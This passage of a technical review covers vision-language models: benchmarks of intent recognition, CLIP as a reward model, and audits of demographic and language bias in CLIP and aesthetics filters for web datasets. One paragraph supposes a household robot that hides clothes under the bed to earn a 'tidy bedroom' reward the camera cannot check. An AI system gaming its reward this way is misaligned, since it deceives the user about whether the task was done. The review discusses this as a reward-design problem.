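The results use macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the 28 motives and averages the scores. Random guessing scored 6.9, and a classifier using the image alone scored 28.9. Hashtags alone scored 19.7, and adding them to the image raised the score to 30.3. Unsplash photographs have no hashtags, so the researchers took them from similar-looking Instagram posts. These hashtags can't add anything about the photographer's reasons that wasn't already in the picture, so the small gain must come from what other people wrote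 about similar pictures.

Some motives were much easier to predict from images than others. The classifier could infer "in love" from couples holding hands and an interest in architecture from buildings, but it did little better than chance on motives such as having an easy life. The labels also reflect gender stereotypes. In the text that came with the pictures, "woman" tended to be associated with being attractive or happy, and "man" with competing and having an exciting life. A system trained to infer motives from appearance could learn these stereotypes as facts about what women and men want.

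Progress since then has been slow. *Multi-Grained Compositional Visual Clue Learning for Image Intent Recognition* (2025) raised macro F1 from a baseline of 32.1 to 35.4. Most of that improvement, 2.6 points, came from descriptions of the 28 motives, written with help from GPT-3.5. The image features again came from ImageNet. By this measure, knowledge from a language model contributed more than the new ways of analysing the picture, but the reverse was true on a measure that gives common motives more weight.

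### Do newer multimodal models infer intentions?

General-purpose models do much better on some tests. In *Human-MME* (2025), models choose a person's intention from a list of options. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 88.1% of the time, GPT-4o 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.4%. *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports high scores for understanding intentions, using a set of more than 300 psychological test items. Models did worse on questions about what other people can see, and larger models were no better at these.

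The high scores may partly reflect easy questions. In *Human-MME*, the large version of Qwen2.5-VL scored only four points higher on intentions than a version with a tenth of the parameters, which got 84.1%. On questions about what had caused the scene, the gap was 18 points. The small gap on intentions suggests that the answer to many of those questions is probably the usual reason for doing what the picture shows. Testing whether a model recognises a particular person's intention would require pictures where the usual reason is wrong.

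*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that with stories told in pictures. In one, Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for her phone, and the expected answer is curiosity. Two pictures later, the phone shows a photograph of several people, and the expected answer becomes a wish to feel close to her family. The benchmark contains 1,000 stories and 4,023 actions, with four questions about each action. Because more than one motive can be right, answers are scored both by F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and by exact match, which requires the full set and nothing else.

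| Model | Input | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Images and text | 55.0% | 31.9% |
| | Text only | 54.0% | 30.6% |
| | Images only | 37.0% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Images and text | 53.7% | 35.7% |
| | Text only | 49.2% | 13.6% |
| | Images only | 38.2% | 27.1% |

In the text-only version, captions replaced the pictures. Grok lost only a point on either measure, so the text contained nearly everything it used. Gemini still found plausible motives without the pictures, but it matched the exact set far less often. It also scored higher on exact match with pictures alone than with text alone. So the images sometimes help a model decide among motives that the text leaves open.

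The three annotators agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.75 and 0.81. They had trained for the task and received corrections on their first 100 answers, and they chose from options that AI models had largely written. This probably explains why they agreed more than the *Intentonomy* workers did, and it makes the kappa weaker evidence of how people would interpret Debbie in their own words.

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,014 video clips from cameras that people wore while they cooked, gardened or repaired things. Each clip stops just before the result of an action becomes visible. The model has to say, without multiple-choice options, what the person is trying to do, why that step matters and what comes next. Another model then scores its answers against those of human annotators. On a sample of 320 clips, people scored 70.7 out of 100 on average, almost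 17 points more than the best model. On the full set, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo had the highest model score, 55.1.

People's own score is far from 100, partly because more than one next step can be reasonable. The human participants thought this was true of about a third of the clips. For example, a person holding a knife over an onion may be about to chop it or to put the knife down and answer the door, and the same evidence fits both intentions. Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 30.4 for naming the step that actually followed, but a different judge gave its suggestions 72.7 for feasibility. When Pan and colleagues let the models see the beginning of the next step, the average score for predicting it rose by 13 points.

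The models also seemed to make limited use of the video. Of the four tested, three did better with a single frame from the end of the clip than with the whole clip. Adding the previous 15 seconds made three of the four worse. Knowing that someone has just buttered a slice of bread should help explain why they are reaching for the jam, so the models may be poor at handling sequences. Training on captions could be part of the reason, since captions seldom mention what happened before or after a picture, but the experiment didn't examine how the models had been trained.

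In familiar scenes, a model can rely on what people usually do. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, removed that help by using short animations in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives another. Psychologists have long used these clips because most adults describe the triangles as if they had thoughts and plans. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, described the clips, and a panel of other models rated how much intention the descriptions contained, from 0 to 5. The nine models averaged 2.3, while non-autistic adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3. On clips where the triangles only chased each other or drifted, the models' scores were much closer to those of the adults.

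Part of the gap may come from how the test was run, since the models saw 16 still frames in a grid instead of a moving film, and human raters scored the adults' descriptions. Still, all nine models fell below the adult average. Good scores on kitchens and dinner parties don't show that a model can recognise purpose in every setting.

None of these results shows what web captions contributed, because the models also learned from books, conversations, instructions and human feedback. Measuring the captions' share would require comparing two assistants with the same language model and later training but different image encoders, one trained with captions and the other on images alone.

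### Can CLIP reward an agent for doing what the user wants?

A user's intention is easier to obtain than a stranger's, because the user can state it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Programming a reward for kneeling is tedious, so researchers tried using CLIP to compute it. The agent acts in a simulation, a virtual camera takes a picture, and the reward is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and of a sentence describing the goal.

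In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used CLIP as the reward model to train a simulated humanoid. With one sentence describing each task, the humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, but not to stand on one leg or cross its arms. The researchers attributed most failures to CLIP's poor handling of spatial detail and to simulations that look unlike real photographs. They also found that larger CLIP models gave better rewards.

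This gain comes from captions, since nobody labelled poses for the purpose. People caption pictures with "lotus position" often enough for CLIP to recognise the pose. An earlier system, MineCLIP (2022), depended more on specialised data. Its developers trained a CLIP-type model on YouTube videos of the game Minecraft and the words players spoke over them, then used it to reward agents for tasks such as shearing a sheep.

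Poses suit the method because the goal is entirely visible. Suppose instead that a household robot were rewarded for matching "a tidy bedroom". It could put the clothes in the wardrobe or push them under the bed. If the camera can't see under the bed, both produce the same picture and the same reward, though the user would care a great deal which one the robot did. A better caption-trained model wouldn't remove the problem because, as with the man with his hand in the bag, the picture doesn't show the difference.

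Wants also go beyond what the user says. Someone who asks an image generator for "a nurse beside a bed" presumably wants a nurse with five fingers on each hand, but a picture with six fingers may match the words just as well. Kirstain and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected such unstated preferences by letting people enter prompts on a website and choose between two generated images. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the choices to produce a scoring model called PickScore. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the similarities of the two images to the prompt, the predicted chance that the user picks the first is

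$$P(1)=\frac{e^{k s_1}}{e^{k s_1}+e^{k s_2}}$$

This looks much like the loss that trained CLIP, but the wrong answers are different. In ordinary caption training, the wrong image comes from some other web page. Here both images were made for the same prompt, and the wrong one is the one a person rejected. The people who wrote the prompts also supplied the labels, whereas onlookers had to guess in the datasets of depicted intentions.

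Plain CLIP predicted which images users chose about 61% of the time, not far above guessing. PickScore, which was trained on human choices, reached about 70%, slightly more than people who tried to guess what the users had chosen (68%). Captions taught CLIP to compare a picture with a prompt, and training on human choices added about nine percentage points of accuracy.

Such a predictor learns what people prefer on average. If 60% of users like bright colours and 40% like muted ones, it will favour bright pictures unless the prompt hints otherwise, and the minority will keep getting images they like less.

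### Does a model act on what it has inferred?

A user may lack information that the model has, and the meaning of a request can depend on that. Zhang and colleagues tested this with coloured blocks on a table. The model's view includes all of them, but a screen hides one from a "director" on the far side. If the hidden block is the largest and the director says "move the largest block to the right", he must mean the largest one he can see.

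The nine models were right 71% of the time when asked directly which blocks the director could see. When asked which block to move, they were right 12% of the time and usually chose the one hidden from the director. Seven of the nine chose the wrong block in every scene, and only Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve scenes right. The models gave these answers without step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers first asked what the director could see and then which block to move, the average rose to 59%. GPT-5.5 improved from no correct scenes to ten out of twelve, while GPT-5.4 still got none right.

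Most of the models therefore had the information they needed about the director but failed to use it. More captions that state intentions wouldn't obviously fix this, since the models fail after recognition. Prompting them to consider the other person's view fixes it for some models, and training could presumably get them to do so without the prompt.

Prompting doesn't always work, though. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in which agents had to coordinate through nonverbal signals, with 200 trials for each model. Telling the models to reason to a specified depth about the other agent's beliefs did not reliably change their behavior. Most failed to signal consistently in one direction, and agents that received clear signals often failed to act on them. The paper suggests reinforcement learning that rewards successful coordination as a possible remedy, but nobody has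 yet tried it on this benchmark.

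## Whose pictures and captions do the filters keep?

Dataset builders discard most web captions before any model learns from them. Audits of LAION's datasets covered only the image-caption pairs that remained after filtering, so they couldn't show whether the filters had removed some people's pictures more often than others'. Researchers could make that comparison after 2023, when the DataComp benchmark's developers released CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs not yet filtered for how well the image and text match.

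### The CLIP filter and how its designers judged it

CLIP filters drop image-caption pairs with low similarity scores, but the cut-off varies. LAION required a score of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, while DataComp kept the top 30% of CommonPool. This put the cut-off at 0.281 with a small CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which model computed the scores.

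Hong and colleagues, who audited the filter, write that its designers chose all these thresholds to improve the trained models' results. That fits DataComp, but Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) report in *LAION-400M* that they selected the 0.3 threshold "based on human inspections".

*DataComp* compared filters by training a CLIP model on each filtered dataset, with the same code and computing budget, and testing it on 38 tasks. Its headline measure was accuracy on ImageNet, which its best filter raised by 6.9 percentage points over no filtering at the largest scale. Schuhmann and colleagues also relied heavily on ImageNet to show that LAION's data could match OpenAI's. ImageNet was a natural choice because classifying its images without labelled examples had been CLIP's best-known achievement, and the test needs no new human ratings. *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods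 for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) even defines the goal of filtering as finding the subset of data that maximises a model's accuracy on such tasks.

ImageNet mostly tests the names of objects and animals. A filter could discard every picture of a woman over sixty and probably score just as well on it. DataComp's developers ran two fairness tests, but these were not among the 38 tasks.

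### Which pairs pass?

Hong and colleagues ran the larger CLIP model over the smallest version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs, and kept the top 30%. They then compared pass rates, the percentage of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

| Pairs | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English text | 48% |
| Text with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Faces classified as female, aged 40–49 | 20% |
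| Faces classified as male, aged 40–49 | 28% |
| Websites hosted in India | 43% |
| Websites hosted in Japan | 10% |
| Stock-photo websites | 65% |
| Social networks | 15% |

The researchers searched the texts for words connected with gender, sexuality, race and religion. Pass rates ranged from about 30% to 70%, and the lowest were for "gay", "Christian", "Latinx", "transgender", "lesbian" and "homosexual". The filters keep captions that mention LGBTQ+ people much less often than English text in general, which has a pass rate of 48%. That is a fairer comparison than the 30% average for the whole collection, because the search words are English.

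The filter's rule may explain much of this. CLIP scores how well the words fit the picture, and sexual orientation is seldom visible. A headline about gay marriage beside a photograph of a parliament would probably score poorly, even if it was accurate. The captions that survive would tend to describe something visible, such as a rainbow flag or two men kissing. If so, the filter reduces the number of examples and also narrows what a model can learn about gay people. Religion is often invisible too, but the result for "Christian" is harder to interpret because the search would also have matched captions for Christian Dior handbags.

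Some of the finer comparisons are less reliable. Captions that combined an Asian keyword with a word for women passed 60% of the time, compared with 48% for men. The pattern was reversed for the European keyword, with 68% for women and 73% for men. Hong and colleagues connect this with the sexualisation of Asian women. They also report that captions combining "Asian" with "Christian" passed 17% of the time, compared with 73% for "European" with "Christian". But they included any combination that appeared in at least ten captions, so the 17% could be two passes out of twelve.

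They also listed the words whose pass rates differed most between captions about women and captions about men. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often in captions about women, and "technology", "career" and "person" in captions about men, by 10 to 20 percentage points. A word needed only 100 appearances to qualify. If those were split evenly between women and men, chance alone would often produce a 10-point difference, and the researchers picked the largest differences from a long list. The stereotypes in the list are suggestive, but some of its words, such as "texas" and "comfortable", could easily be there by chance.

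### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a random sample of 100,000 pictures and looked at those with a single face. They counted 4,390 faces classified as male and 3,090 as female, so male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1%. After filtering, the gap grew to 63.9%. They call this exclusion amplification, because a group that was already smaller lost a larger share of its pictures.

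The pass rates follow from these figures. If $p_m$ and $p_f$ are the pass rates for male and female faces, then

$$1.639=1.421\times\frac{p_m}{p_f},\qquad p_m-p_f=0.038$$

The filters keep about 28.5% of male faces and 24.7% of female faces, a ratio of about 1.15. This leaves about 1,253 male and 764 female faces, and the female share falls from 41.3% to 37.9%.

A gap of 3.8 points has such a large effect because the filter is so strict. If it had kept 93.8% of the male faces and 90% of the female ones, the gap would have been the same, but the male lead would have grown only from 42% to 48%.

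With samples this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. As a check, the researchers also labelled the faces by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those of portraits of people who had stated their own gender and race. Under these labels, 27.6% of male faces and 24.9% of female faces passed, a smaller gap in the same direction.

Age affects pass rates more than gender alone does. Among faces judged to be under 20, more were female, and the female faces were more likely to pass. From 40 to 69 the pattern reverses, with pass rates of 20% to 24% for women and 28% for men. The sample had only 54 women in their sixties, against 290 men, and the filter kept about 12 of the women and 81 of the men. Twelve pictures are too few for a reliable rate, but the three older age groups together leave little doubt that men passed more often.

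White faces made up 66.8% of the sample, yet they passed the filter less often than Latino or Black faces. Only Asian faces passed less often than white ones. This order is uncertain because the race labels come from CLIP's own embeddings, and in a test on faces with known labels, the method classified only 65% of Latina women correctly. But it contradicts the researchers' broader suggestion that the filter keeps well-represented groups at higher rates. Captions that named better-paid or more prestigious jobs passed slightly less often, so the results for occupations don't show a simple bias towards status.

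### Languages, countries and websites

English made up 35.5% of the texts before filtering and, given its 48% pass rate, about 57% afterwards. No other common language had a pass rate above 35%, and the highest rates among them were for Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French. OpenAI trained CLIP mainly on English text, so a filter that uses it can reject a Japanese caption that describes its image well.

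The geographical pattern that Hong and colleagues call Western bias looks more like a bias towards English. Most of the countries with low pass rates are outside the West, but India has the highest rate of the hosting countries in their chart and Japan has the lowest. When they examined English text alone, the differences between Western and other countries became much smaller and in some comparisons disappeared. They suggest that the multilingual part of LAION-5B has the same problem. That may be true, but LAION filtered those pairs with a multilingual version of CLIP and a lower threshold, so the figures don't apply to them directly.

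The differences between kinds of website are even larger. Stock-photo sites have a pass rate 20 points above the next category. Buyers find stock photos by typing what is in them, so sellers have a commercial reason to write captions that match. On a social network, people write for friends who can already see the photograph, so they have less reason to describe it. The filter is therefore more likely to keep an agency's photo of a posed nurse captioned "nurse beside hospital bed" than a photo of a real nurse whose sister wrote "so proud of you". It favors captions written to describe a picture over those written for other purposes, whether or not its designers intended this.

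The filter also doesn't reliably remove what an earlier one missed. DataComp's developers had already run classifiers on texts and pictures to remove sexual and abusive material, and discarded about 19% of the pairs they had downloaded. Hong and colleagues then looked up the websites behind some 400,000 of the remaining pairs and found that 4,104 came from sites that the web company Cloudflare classes as adult, violent or extremist. They read the texts and found 211 that were sexually explicit, including five with words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl".

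Eleven of the 211 also passed the CLIP filter. Scaled up to the full CommonPool, that is about 350,000 texts. The researchers give a range of 250,000 to 450,000, but this is too narrow for a count of eleven. A range of 180,000 to 630,000 would be more realistic. The true number is probably higher, because they read only English texts, looked only at sites in those categories and did not examine the pictures.

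### Does the gap come from the filter or from the alt text?

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a group's pictures may pass more often because they come from websites with better alt text. Pass rates differ enough between websites to make this a serious objection. Suppose every face came from either a stock agency, with a pass rate of 65%, or a social network, with a pass rate of 15%, and the filter treated men and women alike within each. If 27% of the male faces and 19% of the female faces came from agencies, 28.5% of the male faces and 24.5% of the female faces would pass overall, which is almost exactly the observed gap.

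A direct test would compare images of men and women from the same website. Researchers could also pair one caption, such as "doctor talking to a patient", with matched photographs of a man and a woman. If the man's picture scored higher, CLIP's associations would be responsible. Hong and colleagues ran neither test, and they say their pass rates don't establish a cause.

The objection is weaker for language. Nothing suggests that Japanese alt text is so much worse than English that only a tenth of it should be kept, and training mainly on English is an obvious reason for a model to score Japanese text badly.

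Either way, the filtered dataset contains fewer older women, and the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If CLIP gives lower scores to equally good captions on pictures of women, builders need a different scoring model or a separate threshold for each group. If the captions are worse, better captions would help, and a fairer scoring model would still reject many of the old ones.

### Filtering for beauty

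LAION used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores only the picture, to select the attractive images used to train Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined the predictor's output and how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built it.

The predictor is a small network that takes a CLIP embedding and estimates how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. It learned from three sets of ratings:

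| Source of the images | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online photography contests, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | Members of an English-language contest site | 210 |
| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| Pictures with logos from LAION-5B | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

For most images in the last two sets, the score is one person's opinion. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings of AI-generated pictures, and most raters were probably Western, according to the documentation for that set. Members of the contest site judged each photograph against a theme, and pictures for themes such as fear tended to score lower, but the predictor had no information about the theme. Schuhmann said in a video that he chose how to combine the three sets by his own "subjective taste".

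Taylor and colleagues compared the roughly 1.2 billion English-captioned images that scored at least 4.5 with the 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, a threshold that researchers often use for high quality. They measured the effect on different captions with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that the LAION-400M audit used to link groups with topics. Applied to a filter, it is the logarithm of a search term's pass rate divided by the overall pass rate:

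$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,\text{kept})=\log\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid t)}{P(\text{kept})}$$

A positive PMI means images with the term *t* pass more often than average, and a negative one means they pass less often. With natural logarithms, the CLIP filter's 61% pass rate for "woman" or "women" would give a PMI of 0.71 against the 30% for all pairs, but only 0.24 against the 48% for English text. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much for PMI as for pass rates.

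"Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms that Taylor and colleagues tried, and appeared in 15,706 captions of images that scored above 6.5. Terms for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims had negative values, while terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had positive ones. PMI doesn't show how many images passed. The terms "white" and "Latino", with their variants, both had a PMI of -0.95, which is about 39% of the overall pass rate using natural logarithms, but 9,617 images with "white" terms passed and only 26 with "Latino" terms. Two images with "bisexual" passed and none with "non-binary", which is too few to say much about how the predictor scores such pictures.

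The predictor never processes the caption, so the word "gay" can't lower a picture's score. The differences must come from the pictures that people publish with these words. Taylor and colleagues see the result for women as a continuation of the "male gaze" in Western art, in which painters showed women for men to look at. That is plausible, but PMI doesn't show how the women appear. If photographers take more carefully lit portraits of women than of men, a predictor that gives well-lit pictures higher scores would produce the same PMI values, and these would reflect photographers' choices about whom to photograph beautifully.

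### What the museum scores show

The team also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, and none came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or African, ancient American and Oceanian art. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze that judges art by Western taste.

Scores from the other departments suggest a simpler explanation for much of it. The predictor evidently gives low scores to photographs of objects such as pots, statues and jewellery, wherever they were made. Greek and Roman art, the traditional foundation of the Western canon, had no image above 6.5 among 30,011, and the lowest median score of all. European sculpture and decorative arts had one among 37,709. At that rate, the African, Islamic and Egyptian departments, with 32,514 images together, would be expected to have fewer than one. All 60 high-scoring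 images from the Asian department were Japanese woodblock prints.

The predictor also gives higher scores to realistic scenes in a set of paintings from the website WikiArt, mostly by Western artists. Of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted French cityscapes, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Taylor and colleagues say the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism. Filtering by such a measure still removes nearly all the art of cultures that work mainly in sculpture, textiles or pattern, even if the score never depends on where a work comes from. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare similar works from different places, such as Persian and European miniatures.

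### The two filters and gender

| | CLIP filter | Aesthetics filter at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Match between image and text | Image alone |
| Learned from | OpenAI's private image-text pairs | CLIP embeddings and people's ratings |
| Share kept | 30% of CommonPool | About 1 in 1,900 of the images above 4.5 |
| Women | Faces kept less often than men's | Captions mentioning women kept most often |
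| LGBTQ+ terms | Among the lowest pass rates | Kept less often than average |
| Sites that do well | Stock-photo agencies | Independent artists and photographers |

The filters' effects on gender seem opposite partly because the researchers counted different things. Taylor and colleagues searched captions, while Hong and colleagues measured the gap between women and men using faces. When the CLIP filter is also measured by captions, "woman" and "women" do well, at 61%.

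Both results for the CLIP filter can be true because most captions of women don't contain the word "woman". Suppose 10 of 100 pictures of women have "woman" in the caption. At a pass rate of 61%, about 6 of those survive. If 19 of the other 90 also survive, the total is 25, close to the measured rate for female faces. The filter has removed three-quarters of the pictures but raised the share captioned "woman" from 10% to 24%. The same may happen with "man". A CLIP filter probably favours captions that state a visible characteristic over those that give a name or a job, so it changes how captions describe people as well as how many pictures of people remain.

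### Newer filters and scorers

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested the aesthetics predictor and three newer models that score images, including PickScore, the model trained on users' choices between generated pictures. Xu lightened or darkened only the skin in 210 real face photographs. The aesthetics predictor scored the originals highest, or nearly highest, and scored both lighter and darker versions slightly lower. Changing the lightness of the background instead had about the same effect, and blurring the picture had about six times as much. The same test on computer-generated faces had suggested a strong preference for darker skin, but this preference almost vanished on real photographs.

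This fits the description of the predictor as a measure of photorealism, and it makes a simple preference for lighter or darker skin unlikely. It doesn't test whether the predictor scores women above men, or one race above another when hair and facial features differ too. Xu cites an audit in which Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) compared matched images of people from different groups and found that two of the newer scorers, ImageReward and HPS, ranked White people highest. PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals, so anyone who used it to clean a dataset could end up favoring blurry images.

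Other developers have tried to do without OpenAI's CLIP. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, point out that a dataset filtered by an existing model inherits that model's limitations and biases. They first train a new CLIP model on all the data, then use it to select the best-matching 30% or 40% of pairs. These pairs count double in the next round of training, and the researchers repeat the selection after each round. They keep the other pairs in training partly because a model trained only on the pairs it selects can drift towards a biased set of easy examples.

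They judged the method by DataComp's usual tasks, and there seems to be no audit yet of whose pictures it favours. Still, keeping the rejected pairs should reduce exclusion amplification. If the new model selected 28.5% of male faces and 24.7% of female ones, as OpenAI's did, doubling the weight of the selected pairs would raise the lead of male faces over female ones from 42% to about 46%, whereas discarding the rest would raise it to 64%. But the new model could select more unevenly than OpenAI's, because it learns what a good match looks like from the same unbalanced captions.

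## How do curation choices change the trained model?

OpenAI's CLIP filter keeps a smaller share of women's faces than of men's, but that doesn't show how a model trained on the filtered pairs will treat women. The surest way to find out is to train the same model design on each version of the data and compare the results. This is expensive, so the broadest evidence comes from comparing models that already exist.

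### Filters for quality

Ghate and colleagues ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP-type models, which were trained on 26 different datasets. Eighteen of the tests compared how closely a model linked two groups of people with pleasant things (White and Black Americans, women and men, or the young and the old). The other eight compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A positive score meant that the model linked flowers, instruments, women, White people or the young more closely with pleasant things, as people do according to earlier research.

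The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a model adds to its score when the others stay the same. The training dataset mattered most, while architecture, number of parameters and dataset size had no significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, a set of 12 million image-caption pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic "person" token. Models trained on data selected with DFN, a network built to choose training pairs, scored 0.608 higher than the baseline, and models trained on the other large web datasets scored 0.31 to 0.40 higher.

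Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed to improve performance tend to increase bias, and that learned filters like DFN increase it most. But they compared existing models rather than running a controlled experiment, and DFN's data differ from CC12M in much more than the filter. Among the other datasets, the type of filter seems to make little difference. LAION's CLIP-filtered data scored 0.333, while MetaCLIP's data, which Meta selected with word lists instead of a filtering model, scored 0.314. The claim about learned filters therefore depends heavily on DFN.

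The score also mixes prejudice with ordinary knowledge. Models that did better on other tasks separated flowers from insects and instruments from weapons more clearly (correlations of 0.44 to 0.82), so some of DFN's 0.608 may only mean that its models learned more. CC12M's score may be artificially low, because some of the tests used personal names to stand for groups of people, and a model that rarely saw names in training can't have learned much about them. The score can also hide a change in gender associations, because in two of the four versions of the gender test, better-performing models linked men more closely with pleasant things, which lowers the score.

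*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, a Google DeepMind study, includes a controlled comparison of three training sets, each with five billion English pairs from the same web data. OpenAI's CLIP selected the first set, a classifier trained on the web data itself selected the second, and the third was sampled at random. The model trained on CLIP's selection did best on Western benchmarks such as ImageNet, but both filtered sets gave worse results on tests of cultural diversity. This is better evidence that filtering does harm, though the harm is of a different kind. The models trained on filtered data recognised less of the world, which doesn't mean that they stereotyped people more.

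Stricter filtering doesn't always help on ordinary tasks either. Go and colleagues trained small CLIP models on between 50% and 100% of a dataset of about three million pairs, keeping the best-matching ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories of small pictures, was 45.7% with all the data, 46.9% with 80% of it and 42.5% with half. They trained each model only once, so the 1.2-point gain from using 80% could be chance. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained three models per setting on DataComp's smallest pool. They got better results when they gave the best-matching pairs extra weight and kept the rest than when they trained only on the pairs OpenAI's CLIP selected.

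### Keeping only English captions

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the simplest language filter. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of Google's WebLI data: image-caption pairs in English only, pairs in all languages, and those same all-language pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and they trained three models per version to see how much the results varied by chance.

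They tested the models on Dollar Street, which has photographs of household items from 63 countries, and on GeoDE, which has photographs of everyday objects from six world regions. They also used a set of landmark images and the usual Western benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
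| Everyday objects (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Guessing the country (GeoDE) | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

An English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, while a model trained on worldwide data got it right.

Most of the change on Dollar Street doesn't show up in the average, because accuracy fell for pictures from North America and Europe and rose for those from Africa and South America. Each picture is labelled with the household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from households with under $200 a month and 62.4% from those with about $2,000 or more. With translated worldwide captions, this gap shrank from 32.5 points to 27.4. On a test whose concepts and pictures were chosen by native speakers, results improved for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin, but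 not noticeably for Tamil or Swahili.

Worldwide captions in their original languages barely helped on Dollar Street, probably because the test's labels are in English and the model had processed fewer English captions. The country-guessing test avoids this problem because it uses only the image encoder. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 25 pictures per country to predict where new pictures came from. Its accuracy rose by about 14 points with worldwide data, so the encoder had learned more about how places differ.

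But a model can tell countries apart without understanding them. A classifier could use signs of poverty to identify a country, which might reflect a stereotype as much as knowledge. Pouget and colleagues leave the relation between cultural diversity and social bias to later research.

They also propose a compromise: training on translated worldwide data, then switching to English near the end. A model trained on English pairs for the last sixth of its training scored 70.3% on ImageNet, level with the English-only models, and 45.9% on landmarks, two points above them. The paper describes this as better cultural understanding without lower scores on the standard benchmarks, which is true relative to English-only training. However, the late switch gave up more than half of the gain on landmarks, where worldwide data had brought the score to 49.5%. Mixing the two datasets equally throughout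 training gave 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks, which looks like a better compromise for anyone able to train from scratch.

### Does scale remove the trade-off?

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, argue that worldwide captions need not make a model worse in English. They selected their data with lists of words and phrases from Wikipedia and WordNet that covered more than 300 languages. Software matches each caption to the list for its language, then thins out the pairs about common things. If *n* captions match an entry, each match gives a pair this chance of selection:

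$$p=\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n}\right)$$

The original MetaCLIP set the threshold *t* at 170,000 for English. If "wedding" matched 17 million captions, each match would give an image-caption pair a 1% chance of being kept, while a caption that named a rare bird would always be kept. The researchers set a separate *t* for each language so that rare entries supplied about 6% of matches in every language. When they used the English threshold for every language, common words dominated the smaller languages and a small test model lost 3.6 points on ImageNet.

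They then trained a large model on different parts of the result.

| Training data | Pairs processed | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% |

With the same amount of training, worldwide data still lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points. Accuracy rose instead when the model processed 2.3 times as many pairs, enough to include as many English pairs as before. A smaller model lost 0.7 points even with the extra training. A developer can therefore avoid the trade-off with a larger model and more than twice the training, but not on a fixed budget. Chuang and colleagues didn't train an English model on 29 billion pairs, so their comparison can't show whether the same amount of training on English data would have raised ImageNet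 accuracy more.

The gains outside the West are also uneven. Landmark recognition improved by 16 points, while the score for household items rose by less than one point. This may be because local captions often name local landmarks, but few people anywhere post captioned photographs of household items such as stoves, so removing the language filter adds few of them.

The 100-billion-example study found a similar effect. It compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion different pairs with equal computing power. For the largest design, accuracy at guessing the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 40.9% to 46.3%, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%. The paper reports smaller performance gaps between groups, but the improvement was mostly between regions. The gap between rich and poor households on Dollar Street shrank by about one point for two designs and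 grew by 0.6 points for the third.

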